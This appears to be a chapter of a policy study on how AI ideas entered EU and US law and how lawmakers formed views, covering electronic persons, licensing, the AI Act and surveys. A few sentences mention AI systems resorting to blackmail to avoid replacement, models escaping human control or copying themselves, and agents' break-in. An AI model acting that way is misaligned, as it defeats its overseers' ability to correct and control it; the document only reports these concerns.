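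The draft also contained the proposal that made it famous, a legal status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots. Delvaux's committee reached this idea through the law of damages, although it looks like another borrowing from fiction. Under the rules of the time, someone harmed by a robot could claim damages from a maker, owner or user who could have foreseen and avoided the harm. The victim could also claim from the producer by proving that the robot had a defect and that the defect had caused the damage. A robot that learns from its own experience might injure someone without any defect and in a way that nobody could have foreseen, which would leave the victim without a claim under either rule.

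The draft added that the more autonomous a robot is, the less responsible the other parties should be. Taken to its limit, this rule would leave nobody to pay for harm done by a fully autonomous robot. The committee therefore asked the Commission to study six ways of compensating for such harm. These included compulsory insurance, as for cars, a compensation fund that could also receive investments, donations and payments made to robots for their services, and the treatment of robots as electronic persons who would have to make good the damage they caused.

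This argument would work for a machine with no inner life, so the phrase "electronic persons" is poor evidence that the committee thought of robots as people. Donations to a robot are harder to explain by the same argument.

### The adviser's objections

The committee had also commissioned a study, *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics*, from Nathalie Nevejans, a law scholar at the University of Artois in France, who finished it in October 2016. Nevejans (2016) approved of much of the draft but not of its recital on Asimov's laws of robotics. She wrote that Asimov had made the laws vague on purpose, to make his stories more interesting, so they could not serve as legal principles. She also objected that he had written them for robots, while the draft applied them to human beings.

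She objected that the draft mentioned self-awareness in robots without apparent concern. She said people would have to respect conscious robots' rights, and that such robots might destroy humanity if they became faster and more intelligent than humans. She wanted strict regulation of any research that could make a machine conscious.

She argued against electronic persons by comparing them with companies, which the law treats as persons only because human beings stand behind them and act for them. If a human being also stands behind the robot, the new status would complicate the law and achieve nothing, and if nobody does, the law would be treating a machine without will or feeling as somebody who can act. She added that the status would bring rights, and asked whether a farm robot could then demand leave. She concluded that supporters of the idea had a fanciful vision of robots that came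 from novels and films.

The point about rights is weaker than it looks, because a company has legal personality without a right to dignity or a pension. A legislature could give a robot little more than a duty to pay and an account to pay from. Nevejans herself recognised that the draft had the practical aim of making robots liable and did not rest on any claim about consciousness. Her stronger objection was that insurance and a compensation fund, both already on the committee's own list, would serve victims far better.

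### What changed, and who changed it

The European Parliament adopted its *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) on 16 February. The adopted text kept the draft's references to Frankenstein and Asimov but dropped those to self-awareness and the survival of the species. Nevejans had criticised the draft four months earlier for drawing on fiction, but a comparison of her advice with the adopted text gives mixed support for crediting her with the cuts.

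| Nevejans's advice, October 2016 | Adopted text, February 2017 | Followed? |
|---|---|---|
| Take out Asimov's Laws | Kept, in new words | No |
| Take out robot self-awareness | Gone | Yes |
| Take out electronic persons | Kept, as an option "in the long run" | No |
| Repeat the warning about losing control of AI | Warning gone, but a new demand for human control | Partly |
| Avoid the term "smart robot" | Kept | No |
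| Avoid the phrase "robots' liability" | "Civil liability for damage caused by robots" | Yes |
| Hold only human beings liable | Responsibility lies with a human "at least at the present stage" | Partly |

The fourth row is the hardest to explain for anyone who credits Nevejans. She mentioned warnings about AI from Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, thought such fears had some justification, and wrote that the draft's point about keeping control was worth repeating. The Parliament still removed the draft's warning about control.

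The proposed amendments, which the committee published on 26 October 2016 as the European Parliament's *Amendment 1* (2016), offer a better explanation. Five of them concerned the recital on survival. Three liberal members, Marietje Schaake, Kaja Kallas and Matthijs van Miltenburg, wanted to delete it. Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, proposed ending the sentence after the words about surpassing human intellectual capacity. Two other members suggested small changes that kept the warning. Delvaux also kept it, but replaced "within the space of a few decades" with "in a long-term perspective". The adopted recital combines Delvaux's timescale with Voss's ending, leaving only the possibility that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity "in the long-term".

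The Asimov recital seems to have changed in a similar way. Eleftherios Synadinos, a Greek member, proposed deleting it, as Nevejans advised. Therese Comodini Cachia of Malta and Michał Boni of Poland, both from the same centre-right group as Voss, proposed dropping the words about self-awareness and adding that the processes that give robots autonomy and the ability to learn should be subject to Asimov's Laws. The adopted recital omits self-awareness and applies the laws to the makers of robots "with built-in autonomy and self-learning". Dropping self-awareness seems to follow Nevejans's advice, but it came with wording that gave Asimov a larger role, which she had opposed.

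The committee made these changes. The European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), which the committee sent to the full chamber in January, already had the new wording of both recitals. Committees of the Parliament usually settle rival amendments by negotiating compromise texts, which would explain the sentences that draw on two or three amendments.

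The dates also leave it unclear whether Nevejans influenced the amendments. She wrote in French and finished in the month they appeared, so members may not have read her before writing them. Her influence is more plausible in the passages on liability. The draft had asked for rules on how "a machine can be held – partly or entirely – responsible", which she called wrong. The adopted text refers to the liability "of various actors". It also omits the robots' investments and donations, although "not only" remains in that clause with nothing to complete it.

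But Delvaux made similar changes in her own amendments, which Parltrack's *Activities of Mady Delvaux related to 2015/2103(INL)* collects. For example, she changed a robot's "education" to "training" and its harmful "behaviour" to "functioning". Any lawyer on the committee might have seen the problem without help. The adopted resolution cites a different expert source in its opening lines, a study of cyber-physical systems by the Parliament's technology assessment unit. That unit also helped write the ethical charter in the resolution's annex.

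### The debate in the chamber

On 15 February, the day before the vote, members debated the text. The verbatim record, listed under its Polish title, *Przepisy prawa cywilnego dotyczące robotyki* (European Parliament, 2017), suggests a motive for the liberals' deletions. Kallas said that books and films were good at starting emotional discussions about robots but were a poor basis for decisions, and that anyone who thought of robots in terms of *Star Wars* or *Terminator* would get them wrong. She also argued that a tax on robots would kill innovation. Dita Charanzová, a Czech liberal, was honoured that the report mentioned her country's part in inventing the word "robot", but she thought it wrong to mix science fiction with a real need to address liability. She dismissed electronic persons as "pure science fiction".

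Delvaux opened the debate by saying that robots did not belong to science fiction and that nobody proposed to treat them as human beings. Both sides thus dismissed the other's thinking as fiction, much as Olson and Lord Ranger did when they set films aside. The European Parliament's *Civielrechtelijke bepalingen over robotica* (2017) records some members' explanations of their votes. Andrejs Mamikins, a Latvian Social Democrat, supported electronic personality because it would help victims get compensation where no human was fully responsible. Branislav Škripek, a Slovak conservative, feared that the Parliament was going against the order of creation by attributing human rights to artificial intelligence, which the resolution did not do. The two men understood the phrase "electronic personality" differently.

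The official figures for the vote differ. The summary in the European Parliament's procedure file, *Civil law rules on robotics*, gives 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions. A press release from the European Parliament (2017) and Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income* both give 396 to 123, with 85 abstentions. In both counts, supporters outnumbered opponents by more than three to one.

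Delvaux was still bitter. The draft had said that governments should seriously consider a general basic income, and a recital in the committee's report had suggested looking at a tax on the work of robots. The full chamber rejected both ideas, and Agence Europe quoted her complaint about a "coalition of the right" that refused an open debate. The decisive fight in the chamber was over jobs and money, and the creatures in the first recital stayed in the text unchanged.

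### Electronic persons after 2017

The Commission does not have to follow such a resolution, but it must give reasons if it refuses. Carlos Moedas, the commissioner who answered in the debate, listed European laws that already applied to robots and said the Commission was reviewing the directive on defective products, but he did not mention electronic persons.

A year later Nevejans took her objection outside the Parliament. She told potential supporters that the Commission's coming strategy on AI might include legal personality for robots, and that she had written an open letter to oppose this (Nevejans, 2018). Cuddy (2018), in *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU*, quoted the letter's description of this status as "nonsensical and non-pragmatic". The letter had 162 signatories when Delvaux replied in April 2018.

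Delvaux said that the experts had read only part of her report. She argued that it asked the Commission to study what a legal status would mean, and did not call for one. Hansens also reported, in *European Parliament does not want to give robots human rights*, that Delvaux had personally preferred to hold responsible whoever was best placed to prevent the risk. The documents support her on both points. The adopted clause asks the Commission to "explore, analyse and consider" the options. One of her amendments of October 2016 asked the Commission to weigh strict liability against a "risk management approach", and in the debate she named these as the two choices, leaving out electronic persons.

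Still, her draft had also called the question of legal status increasingly urgent, and a parliament makes an idea respectable by asking for a study of it. The experts were objecting to giving the idea that respectability, as well as to a proposal she had not quite made.

The Parliament settled the question in October 2020, in a resolution on civil liability for AI. It said that AI systems did not need legal personality, because someone who builds, deploys or interferes with a system is nearly always behind the harm it does. An expert group advising the Commission had reached the same conclusion a year earlier. Parltrack lists Axel Voss, who had cut the warning about survival in 2016, as the member in charge of the 2020 text. Nevejans got the result she wanted, but it came four years after her study, following an open letter, another expert group and a change of rapporteur.

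European law later dealt with part of the original problem through a 2024 directive on defective products. The directive covers software, including AI, and lets courts presume a defect when technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove. Member states must apply it to products sold from 9 December 2026. Asimov's influence on later law is weaker. *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* compares his laws with the EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation and finds the same first principle, avoiding harm to people. The regulation binds people rather than robots, as Delvaux's recital had proposed for Asimov's laws.

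### Licensing in the United States

The American proposal to license AI has a shorter history. In May 2023 Sam Altman told the Senate that the government should license and test AI models above a certain level of capability. On 8 September, Blumenthal and Hawley published their framework for an AI law, and its first point was a licensing regime under an independent oversight body. Companies would have to register with this body if they build sophisticated general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, or models used for high-risk purposes such as facial recognition. To keep a licence they would have to manage risks, test models before release and report harmful incidents.

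The order of events and the focus on the most capable models both fit the theory that the senators took the idea of licences from OpenAI. But similar proposals were circulating at the time. In January 2023 Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, argued in the *New York Times* for an agency that would regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. In July, Lindsey Graham and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a bill that would have required the largest online platforms to obtain federal licences. Graham's comparison of AI to nuclear power plants in May may owe more to his work on that bill than to Altman.

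Other parts of the framework came from different sources. It called for strong conflict-of-interest rules to stop the regulated companies from capturing the oversight body, a danger that both Marcus and Hawley had described in May. It proposed that people harmed by AI should be able to sue, which was Hawley's own remedy and one that companies generally dislike. It also asked for "safety brakes" on AI in high-risk situations, a phrase that appears in a policy blueprint Microsoft published nine days after the May hearing. The two senators therefore drew on industry for only one of these three proposals.

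Blumenthal and Hawley also turned individual points from hearings into bills. In June 2023, four weeks after the May hearing at which several senators blamed Section 230 for the harms of social media, they introduced a bill to deny AI companies its protection. Hawley had been trying to narrow Section 230 since 2019, so the hearing probably gave him an occasion for the bill more than the idea for it. In December he asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, but Ted Cruz objected, and one objection is enough to block such a request.

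Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025, the same year that Altman called prior approval "disastrous". It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy and forbid developers to release their most advanced systems without taking part, with fines of at least $1 million a day for violations. The tests would look for signs that a system might escape human control, a subject that had hardly come up in May 2023. The bill dropped the licence the senators had proposed earlier. An agency that grants licences can refuse one, while the new programme would mainly produce information for the government and Congress, which would decide later what to do with it.

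On the same day, Hawley joined Dick Durbin on a bill that would let people sue over AI systems as they would over other defective products. Graham's 2023 example of a faulty ladder fits this approach.

None of this had led to a federal licensing or testing law by September 2026, when Hawley held a hearing on the break-in by OpenAI's agents.

### General-purpose models in the EU AI Act

The European Union did pass a law, after ChatGPT led lawmakers to revise the draft. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 sorted AI systems by their intended purpose. A program that selects job applicants would count as high-risk and have to meet strict requirements, whereas a spam filter would have almost none. A model that can do both jobs and thousands of others has no obvious place in this scheme, and the proposal contained no rules for such models.

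The Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, was discussing the gap a year before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. In November 2021 it circulated a text with an article on "general purpose AI systems" that would have left most of them outside the law. By the time the governments agreed their common position on 6 December 2022, they had reversed themselves and wanted such systems to meet adapted versions of the high-risk requirements if customers could use them for high-risk purposes. ChatGPT had been out for only six days, too short a time to have caused this change, though the usual account is that it frightened lawmakers into closing the gap.

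Companies were making their case outside the hearings at that stage. *Time* magazine reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had told European officials in 2022 that its GPT-3 model was not in itself a high-risk system. Meanwhile, campaigners including the Future of Life Institute had asked for the law to cover general-purpose systems.

The Parliament's position, adopted in June 2023, reflects the release of ChatGPT. It sets separate duties for the developers of "foundation models", the large models on which other products are built. Developers of systems that generate text or pictures would also have to disclose that a machine had produced the content and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training. The Council's earlier text contains nothing like these disclosure and copyright duties, which were a response to complaints that became common only once millions of people were using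 such products.

In the final negotiations France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for the models themselves, partly because French and German companies were building them. The compromise of December 2023 set two levels of duties. Every developer of a general-purpose model has to document it and respect copyright. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Altman had suggested a computing threshold to Senator Ossoff in May, but the negotiators had a closer precedent in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

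The warning that the Parliament cut in 2017 also returned in the AI Act. A recital lists risks that developers of the largest models should consider, including models that copy themselves and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". That phrase comes from the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the EU signed at the British AI Safety Summit in November 2023. The voluntary code of practice that the Commission published for these developers in 2025 goes further and names loss of control as one of four risks that signatories must assess.

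Goldmann and Plümer found that the Parliament's stories about AI hardly changed after ChatGPT, which is consistent with this history. A chapter on general-purpose models is a large change to a law, but it is still based on the idea that the right rules will keep the technology under control.

### How the law defines AI

A legal definition is the closest a legislature comes to an official view of AI. Members at hearings treat AI as a tool, an industry, a national asset or an agent, but the definitions use only two of these views.

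| Text | What it covers | Closest picture |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament's robotics resolution, 2017 | A machine with a body that adapts to its surroundings, may learn and is not alive | Agent |
| US defence act, 2018 | Among others, systems that think or act like a human or work without much human oversight | Agent |
| US National AI Initiative Act, 2020 | Machine-based systems that predict, recommend or decide, for objectives that humans define | Tool |
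| Commission's AI Act proposal, 2021 | Software built with listed techniques that produces outputs for objectives that humans define | Tool |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Machine-based systems with some autonomy that infer how to produce outputs, for explicit or implicit objectives | Tool with some traits of an agent |

The robotics definition came closest to the films. The European Parliament required "at least a minor physical support", so ChatGPT would not have qualified as a smart robot. The condition that a robot is not alive seems to come from an amendment by Delvaux, and may be the only clause in these five definitions added to reassure people.

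The later definitions come largely from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, whose experts wrote one in 2019. Congress used it almost word for word in the 2020 act. In November 2023, while the Europeans were still negotiating the AI Act, the OECD dropped the requirement that humans define the objectives, and the AI Act did the same. The change matters for the questions that Krishnamoorthi and Dunn asked in 2025. A system that resorts to blackmail to avoid being replaced is not obviously pursuing an objective that a human defined, so a lawyer could dispute whether the American definition covers it.

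The drafters do not seem to have reached these definitions by asking witnesses. The threshold that Altman suggested to Ossoff would have identified powerful models without defining AI. The distinction between narrow and general AI, which members had learned by 2018, is not in the law either. Under the AI Act, a "general-purpose" model is one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks, even if it does none of them as well as a person.

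### How often talk became text

Of the ideas followed here, only the rules for general-purpose models became binding law, and government negotiators had begun writing them before the public had heard of ChatGPT. Licensing got as far as a published framework, and the change to Section 230 got as far as a bill. Asimov's Laws and electronic persons were included in a resolution, but the Parliament later disowned the idea of electronic persons. Robot self-awareness and the survival of the species got no further than a draft in their original form. These are only a handful of cases that left good records, so we can't use them to estimate how often such ideas become law.

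The failure of most AI bills in Congress is weak evidence about AI in particular, because most bills fail. Members introduce well over 10,000 bills in each two-year Congress and enact a few hundred, roughly one in fifty. The bill against deceptive AI in political advertising that Klobuchar and Hawley introduced on the day of the September 2023 hearing got through committee in 2024, which most bills do not, and then expired. A researcher who counted only statutes would conclude that witnesses, companies and film-makers all had no influence.

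Narrow bills about harm to identifiable people do better. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate pictures of people without their consent, including pictures made with AI. Cruz, who opposes licensing, introduced the bill after a Texas family asked his office for help. He held a hearing on the subject about a week later, so the hearing publicised an idea that was already in a bill.

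Text from a failed bill can also become law through a later one. The FUTURE of AI Act, which never passed, proposed the advisory committee that Olson and Delaney wanted in 2017. It also defined AI in five parts, several of which follow a scheme from the standard university textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. The scheme sorts AI systems by whether they think or act, and whether they do so like humans or rationally. Congress put a close version of the definition into the annual defence act in 2018, five years before Russell testified to Blumenthal's subcommittee. In 2020 it created a national advisory committee on AI in another defence act. Neither the definition nor the committee had a separate vote.

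## Experiments, surveys and social media as checks on transcripts

A bill's history shows what a legislature did with an idea, but not whether an argument changed anyone's mind. Researchers have tried to find out without relying on hearings by randomly assigning lawmakers to receive different messages and comparing their responses, tracking what members of Congress post online from week to week, and questioning officials privately. Most of this work concerns state legislators and local officials rather than the national lawmakers in the transcripts.

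### An experiment by email

In late 2021 Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, political scientists at Purdue University, worked with a nonpartisan AI think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States, inviting them to a webinar that December. They wrote six versions of the email and assigned them at random (Schiff and Schiff 2024, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*). Some versions told a story, such as the mistaken arrest of Robert Williams because of facial recognition, or the growing competition between the United States and China. Others gave neutral facts and a fact sheet. Some emails covered economic and geopolitical effects, and others covered social and ethical ones. A control version only described the think tank and linked to its website.

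A chair picks the witnesses at a hearing, so they are not chosen at random. In the experiment, the groups of legislators should have been alike on average except for the email, so the email should explain any large difference in how they responded.

Schiff and Schiff counted a response if a legislator clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it. Legislators who received a story responded about 30 percent more often than those who received the control version, and expert information worked equally well. This is a relative increase, so it would raise a response rate of 10 in 100 to 13 in 100, but a rate of 2 in 100 to less than 3 in 100. Whether the subject was economic or ethical made no difference in either party. Legislators in states that had not yet passed a law on AI were more likely to respond, as were those in legislatures with more staff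 and longer sessions.

Schiff and Schiff conclude that stories are at least as persuasive as expert information, but they measured interest rather than persuasion. A legislator may click a link in the email because the story is alarming, because it sounds wrong, or because a webinar looks useful. In a well-staffed legislature, the person clicking may be an aide. Opening the email would be an even weaker measure of interest, since people have to open many messages to find out that they don't want them.

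Research on other subjects suggests that a message can attract lawmakers' attention without winning their agreement. *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* (Brennen, 2025) describes a Penn State study of messages about substance use. But *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire* (Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues, 2021) found that stories can reduce state legislators' support for childcare policies. An advocate who counted only clicks could think such a story had succeeded.

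Adam Zelizer's field experiment had a better outcome measure, the positions legislators took on bills. In the Niskanen Center interview *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, he describes working for a caucus in a Southern state legislature, where he briefed about 75 legislators in person. He prepared briefings on 16 real bills and gave each legislator four at random, so he could compare their positions on bills he had and had not explained to them. A similar trial with AI bills would test whether expert advice changes lawmakers' positions, which witness lists and transcripts cannot show.

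The stories in the Schiffs' emails were about real people and rivalries. The result supports the idea that lawmakers respond to stories, but it is not evidence that they respond to fiction such as *The Terminator*.

### Who follows whom on Twitter

Members of Congress can post on social media without the chair, witnesses or five-minute limit of a hearing, although their staff write many of the posts. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, used posts on Twitter (now X) from January 2017 to December 2019 to test whether the public influences how Congress talks about AI. He collected 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI, 5,773 *New York Times* articles that mentioned artificial intelligence, and the tweets of nearly everyone who served in Congress in those years. Of the members' tweets, about 1.1 million in total, 1,477 were about AI. Fewer than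 half of the members had tweeted about it.

Schiff then used lists of words to look for three frames: innovation (with words such as "startup" and "productivity"), ethics ("bias" and "privacy") and competition ("China" and "arms race"). He kept a word only if at least three quarters of its uses in a random sample fitted the frame. One tweet could have several frames. For example, the ethics list includes "threat", so a tweet that called Chinese AI a threat would count as both ethics and competition.

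The lists worked well on short texts. Schiff labeled 1,000 tweets from Congress by hand and compared his labels with the lists' results, which gave F1 scores between 0.87 and 0.93 out of 1. He did not run this check on the newspaper articles. The innovation list flagged about nine in ten of them, probably because long articles are likely to contain a word such as "change", "growth" or "billion".

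At the beginning of 2017 almost none of Congress's AI tweets mentioned ethics, but by the end of 2019 about half did. The share mentioning competition rose from almost zero to about a quarter. Among the public's AI tweets, the share mentioning ethics rose only from 5 or 6 percent to about 8 percent. Congress was thus turning to ethics three years before ChatGPT, when members of the public who tweeted about AI were mostly interested in business.

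#### The test of influence

Two series that both rise over three years will look related even if they have nothing to do with each other. Schiff therefore counted the tweets in each week, removed the trends, and asked whether Congress tweeted more about AI than expected in weeks when the public did. His basic equation is

y(t) = a + b × x(t) + e(t),

where y(t) is the number of AI tweets from Congress in week t, x(t) is the number from the public, and e(t) is everything else, including habits that carry over from one week to the next. If b is positive, Congress tends to be busier when the public is. The table gives the effect of an unusually busy week among the public, one standard deviation above normal.

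| Subject of the tweets | Extra tweets from Congress | Increase | Chance of so strong a link if there were none |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in general | 1.49 | 22% | 0.3% |
| Innovation | 0.46 | 20% | 1.5% |
| Ethics | 0.26 | 13% | 14.9% |
| Competition | 0.03 | 4% | 73.3% |

Public attention predicted congressional attention to AI in general and to innovation, but not clearly to ethics or competition. Schiff expected the public to have a special influence on ethics, because campaigners, companies and officials all said the public should be heard on it. He suggests that lawmakers may listen only to the messages they like, or that the public may care more about AI's economic promise than its ethical risks.

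These results rest on very few tweets. Schiff calculated the percentages from an average of 6.66 AI tweets a week from Congress, but 1,477 tweets over three years is about 9.5 a week. Using that average would reduce the first increase to about 16 percent. Congress sent only two or three tweets a week about ethics, so the study could easily have missed a modest influence.

The direction of influence is also uncertain. When Schiff reversed the equation, busy weeks in Congress predicted a 2.4 percent increase among the public. He reads the gap between 22 and 2.4 percent as a sign that the public leads. But both calculations compare Congress and the public within the same week, and both links were about equally unlikely to be due to chance. A news story that prompted both groups to tweet would also produce this pattern, with a larger percentage for Congress because its small weekly total varies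 more.

Vector autoregression, a second method, handles this better because it uses past weeks to predict later ones and includes the public, Congress and the *New York Times* together. The public's earlier tweets explained 9 or 10 percent of the variation in Congress's AI tweets, the newspaper explained 4 or 5 percent, and Congress had almost no effect on the public. This supports Schiff's reading, although past weeks predicted little in his simpler models. The public's frames again made a difference only for innovation.

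So Congress probably didn't get its ethics frame from the mass of #AI tweets. The frame may have come from newspapers, since the *New York Times* covered ethics heavily and its link with Congress on that subject was a little stronger than the public's. It may also have come from campaigners, witnesses or colleagues, and the tweet data isn't enough to tell these sources apart.

### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

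In a survey, everyone is asked the same question, including people who would never speak about AI in public. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) compares survey responses from before and after ChatGPT. CivicPulse, a nonprofit that surveys officials, drew random samples of elected officials from US counties, municipalities and townships with more than 1,000 residents. The survey was completed by 524 officials in spring 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023. The article's main text gives no response rate, but it warns that those who took part may differ from those who did not.

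Agreement that the government should regulate AI rose from 56 to 74 percent overall, from 43 to 68 percent among Republicans, and from 75 to 84 percent among Democrats. The overall rise of 18 points is too large to be due to chance. The difference between the two parties' increases was not statistically significant and may be due to chance.

Hatz and colleagues found no significant change in how officials expected AI to affect specific areas such as jobs, surveillance and democracy, or in their support for specific policies. In the two years' combined answers about 2025 to 2050, 83 percent expected more surveillance and 69 percent expected more misinformation. On local jobs, 48 percent expected fewer and 17 percent expected more. But 62 percent expected more innovation in the United States.

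The evidence for stability is weaker than the evidence for the rise. Hatz and colleagues showed each official only five of 15 policy proposals, so each proposal got roughly 170 answers a year. With so few answers, a real ten-point change in support for a proposal could be indistinguishable from chance. The questions about effects got more answers, so those results are firmer, though small changes could still go undetected.

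Answers to one broad question did change. In 2022, 37 percent of officials expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be positive and 35 percent expected it to be negative. A year later the figures were 22 and 55 percent. Officials became much more pessimistic about AI in general while giving similar answers about its particular effects. They may have absorbed the pessimism of news coverage without forming a new idea of how AI would cause harm, or they may have had a new worry that the survey did not list. The listed risks ranged from data security to great power war, but don't seem to have included a system that escapes its makers' control.

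The two samples contained different people, so Hatz and colleagues could not tell who had changed their minds. They also could not attribute the change to ChatGPT, because other AI products came out in the same year. Over half of the officials said they were not informed enough to make decisions about AI, a useful admission that members seldom make at a hearing.

### What state legislators answered and what they argued

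Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, compared a survey of state legislators with debate records on four state AI laws. They invited 7,355 legislators to take the survey in December 2021, as a follow-up to the email experiment, and 129 offices in 44 states replied, a response rate of about 2 percent. Republicans made up 65 percent of the sample but 54 percent of all state legislators. Those who replied were probably more interested in AI than most of their colleagues, and weighting by party cannot correct for that.

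Respondents mostly agreed across party lines. About 65 percent wanted to start regulating AI now rather than wait, and 73 percent, including 76 percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans, considered its social and ethical risks a major concern. The parties disagreed about methods. Two thirds of Democrats preferred formal government regulation, compared with 38 percent of Republicans, most of whom wanted lighter oversight.

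Agreement about the risks was fragile in the debates. In 2019 an Idaho House committee considered a bill on software that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. Supporters first argued that the software could be racially biased. One representative denied that such bias existed, and the lawyer Mark Manweiler called it a theoretical problem compared with the unfairness of bail. The sponsor, the Republican Greg Chaney, then argued instead that nobody could see how the software weighed each factor. "At a minimum we need to see inside the black box", he said. The legislature removed the requirement that the software be free from bias, kept the one for openness, and passed the bill unanimously.

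In this case the transcripts correct the survey. A respondent who ticked "major concern" could have meant either bias or secrecy, but in the hearing members had to say which, and the agreement held only for secrecy. Jacobson and colleagues found much the same in Illinois and Colorado, where debates became partisan when they turned to race.

Jacobson and colleagues also asked legislators to rank seven groups by how important it was to listen to them. Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did. Both parties placed academics second on ethical questions and third on security and competitiveness. Two Colorado bills fit these answers. In 2021, insurers opposed a bill about AI in insurance pricing, and consumer and civil rights groups supported it. No academic testified, and the vote split along party lines. A year later, six academics supported a bill to restrict facial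 recognition, and some Republicans voted for it. The bills differed in many other ways, so the academics may not explain the difference in votes.

### Members of Congress and their staff

In the newest large survey, the consulting firm Penta Group questioned 2,060 American policymakers and senior staff in Congress, the administration and federal agencies. *AI use surges among policymakers* (Hawkins, 2026), published by Axios in April, reported that 27 percent said AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17 percent in 2025, which put AI level with experts and web searches. It also reported that 69 percent of Republicans and 57 percent of Democrats used AI daily, while 5 percent of Republicans and 13 percent of Democrats avoided it entirely. Penta's *What June 2 Tells Us About AI in the Next Congress* (2026) reported that the surveyed policymakers named AI more often than any other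 subject as needing more federal regulation.

The survey's response rate does not seem to be public. Even if all 535 voting members of Congress had answered, they would make up only about a quarter of the sample, so the results mostly describe staff and officials. The results are still relevant to where lawmakers' ideas come from. If an aide asks a chatbot for background on AI regulation, part of the briefing comes from a product of a company that the regulation would affect, and that source does not appear on any witness list.

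In a CNCT Capitol Pulse survey of congressional aides, 57.5 percent of Republicans and 57 percent of Democrats wanted a "reasonable combination" of federal and state rules for AI, according to HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS*. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) reports the same result without a sample size or response rate. The word "reasonable" probably made that option more appealing.

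Members' public positions were much more divided. For NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI*, the journalist Anusha Mathur used statements and bills to classify 256 members as generally positive about AI, generally critical, or mixed. Nearly 70 percent of Republicans were classified as positive and nearly 60 percent of Democrats as critical. Mathur emailed members to check the labels, but fewer than one in five of the 256 replied, 10 with interviews and 38 with statements.

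The replies reveal more than the totals. Mathur at first put a dozen more Democrats in the critical group, but their press staff objected that the label was too simple. Dave Min, a California Democrat, had warned at a roundtable that without a better response to AI "we're going to have a revolution on our hands". When Mathur wrote to him, Min sent a statement that praised exciting innovation before mentioning the risks, and Mathur moved him to the mixed group. Either version could be closer to what Min thinks, because the warning suited an audience worried about jobs and the statement suited a politician who did not want a journalist to list him as an opponent of AI. An emailed statement is no more private than a hearing, so it can't resolve what a transcript leaves unclear about a lawmaker's views.

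In Britain, YouGov surveyed 108 of the 650 members of the House of Commons in 2023 for the Appraise network. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) found that only 23 percent felt they understood what AI meant for citizens and society, while 44 percent were optimistic about it. The government planned to rely on existing regulators, but just 6 percent of the MPs surveyed thought those regulators had the skills to handle AI, according to UK Tech News' *Just 6% of MPs trust regulators to govern AI, survey finds* (2023).

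### How the results compare with the transcripts

| Study | Whom it covers | When | What the researchers recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schiff | Members of Congress | 2017–19 | Tweets |
| Schiff and Schiff | State legislators | 2021 | Clicks and webinar attendance |
| Jacobson and colleagues | State legislators | 2021–22 | Answers to a survey |
| Hatz and colleagues | Local elected officials | 2022 and 2023 | Answers to a survey |
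| Appraise | British MPs | 2023 | Answers to a survey |
| Hawkins | Federal officials and senior staff | 2026 | Answers to a survey |
| NOTUS | Members of Congress | 2026 | Public statements and bills |

Studies disagree about whether ChatGPT changed lawmakers' minds. Suter and colleagues found a steep rise in talk about ethics and regulation, while Goldmann and Plümer found that the European Parliament kept telling the same stories. Surveys of local American officials fit both findings, since the officials wanted regulation much more in 2023 than before but expected largely the same effects from AI. They answered anonymously, which suggests that the rise in talk about regulation was more than performance. But they were town and county officials, and most thought they were unlikely to make decisions about AI soon. Schiff's tweet data also show that Congress had begun to talk about ethics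 by 2019, so part of the later rise may have continued an existing trend.

The surveys and the speeches partly conflict on party differences. Chueri and Törnberg found that a member's party strongly affected whether a speech presented AI as a threat to work or an opportunity. Hatz and colleagues found that Democrats and Republicans expected mostly similar effects and disagreed mainly about what the government should do. Speeches may exaggerate party differences in members' views of AI, because a member who opposes regulation has a reason to stress the benefits. But the speeches come from many countries, and most were given after Hatz and colleagues' survey. The NOTUS database suggests that American parties have moved apart since that survey, which would also explain the conflict.

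Republican state legislators gave companies more weight in their rankings, which matches congressional witness lists, where industry's share of AI witnesses peaked under the Republican Congress of 2025. But academics' share fell that year, even though Republican state legislators had ranked them second on ethical questions. Either members of Congress value academics less than state legislators do, or committees in 2025 were not asking ethical questions.

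None of these studies follows the same lawmakers from a private questionnaire to a public hearing. Jacobson and colleagues come closest, but the legislators who answered their survey may not be the ones who spoke in Idaho, Illinois or Colorado.
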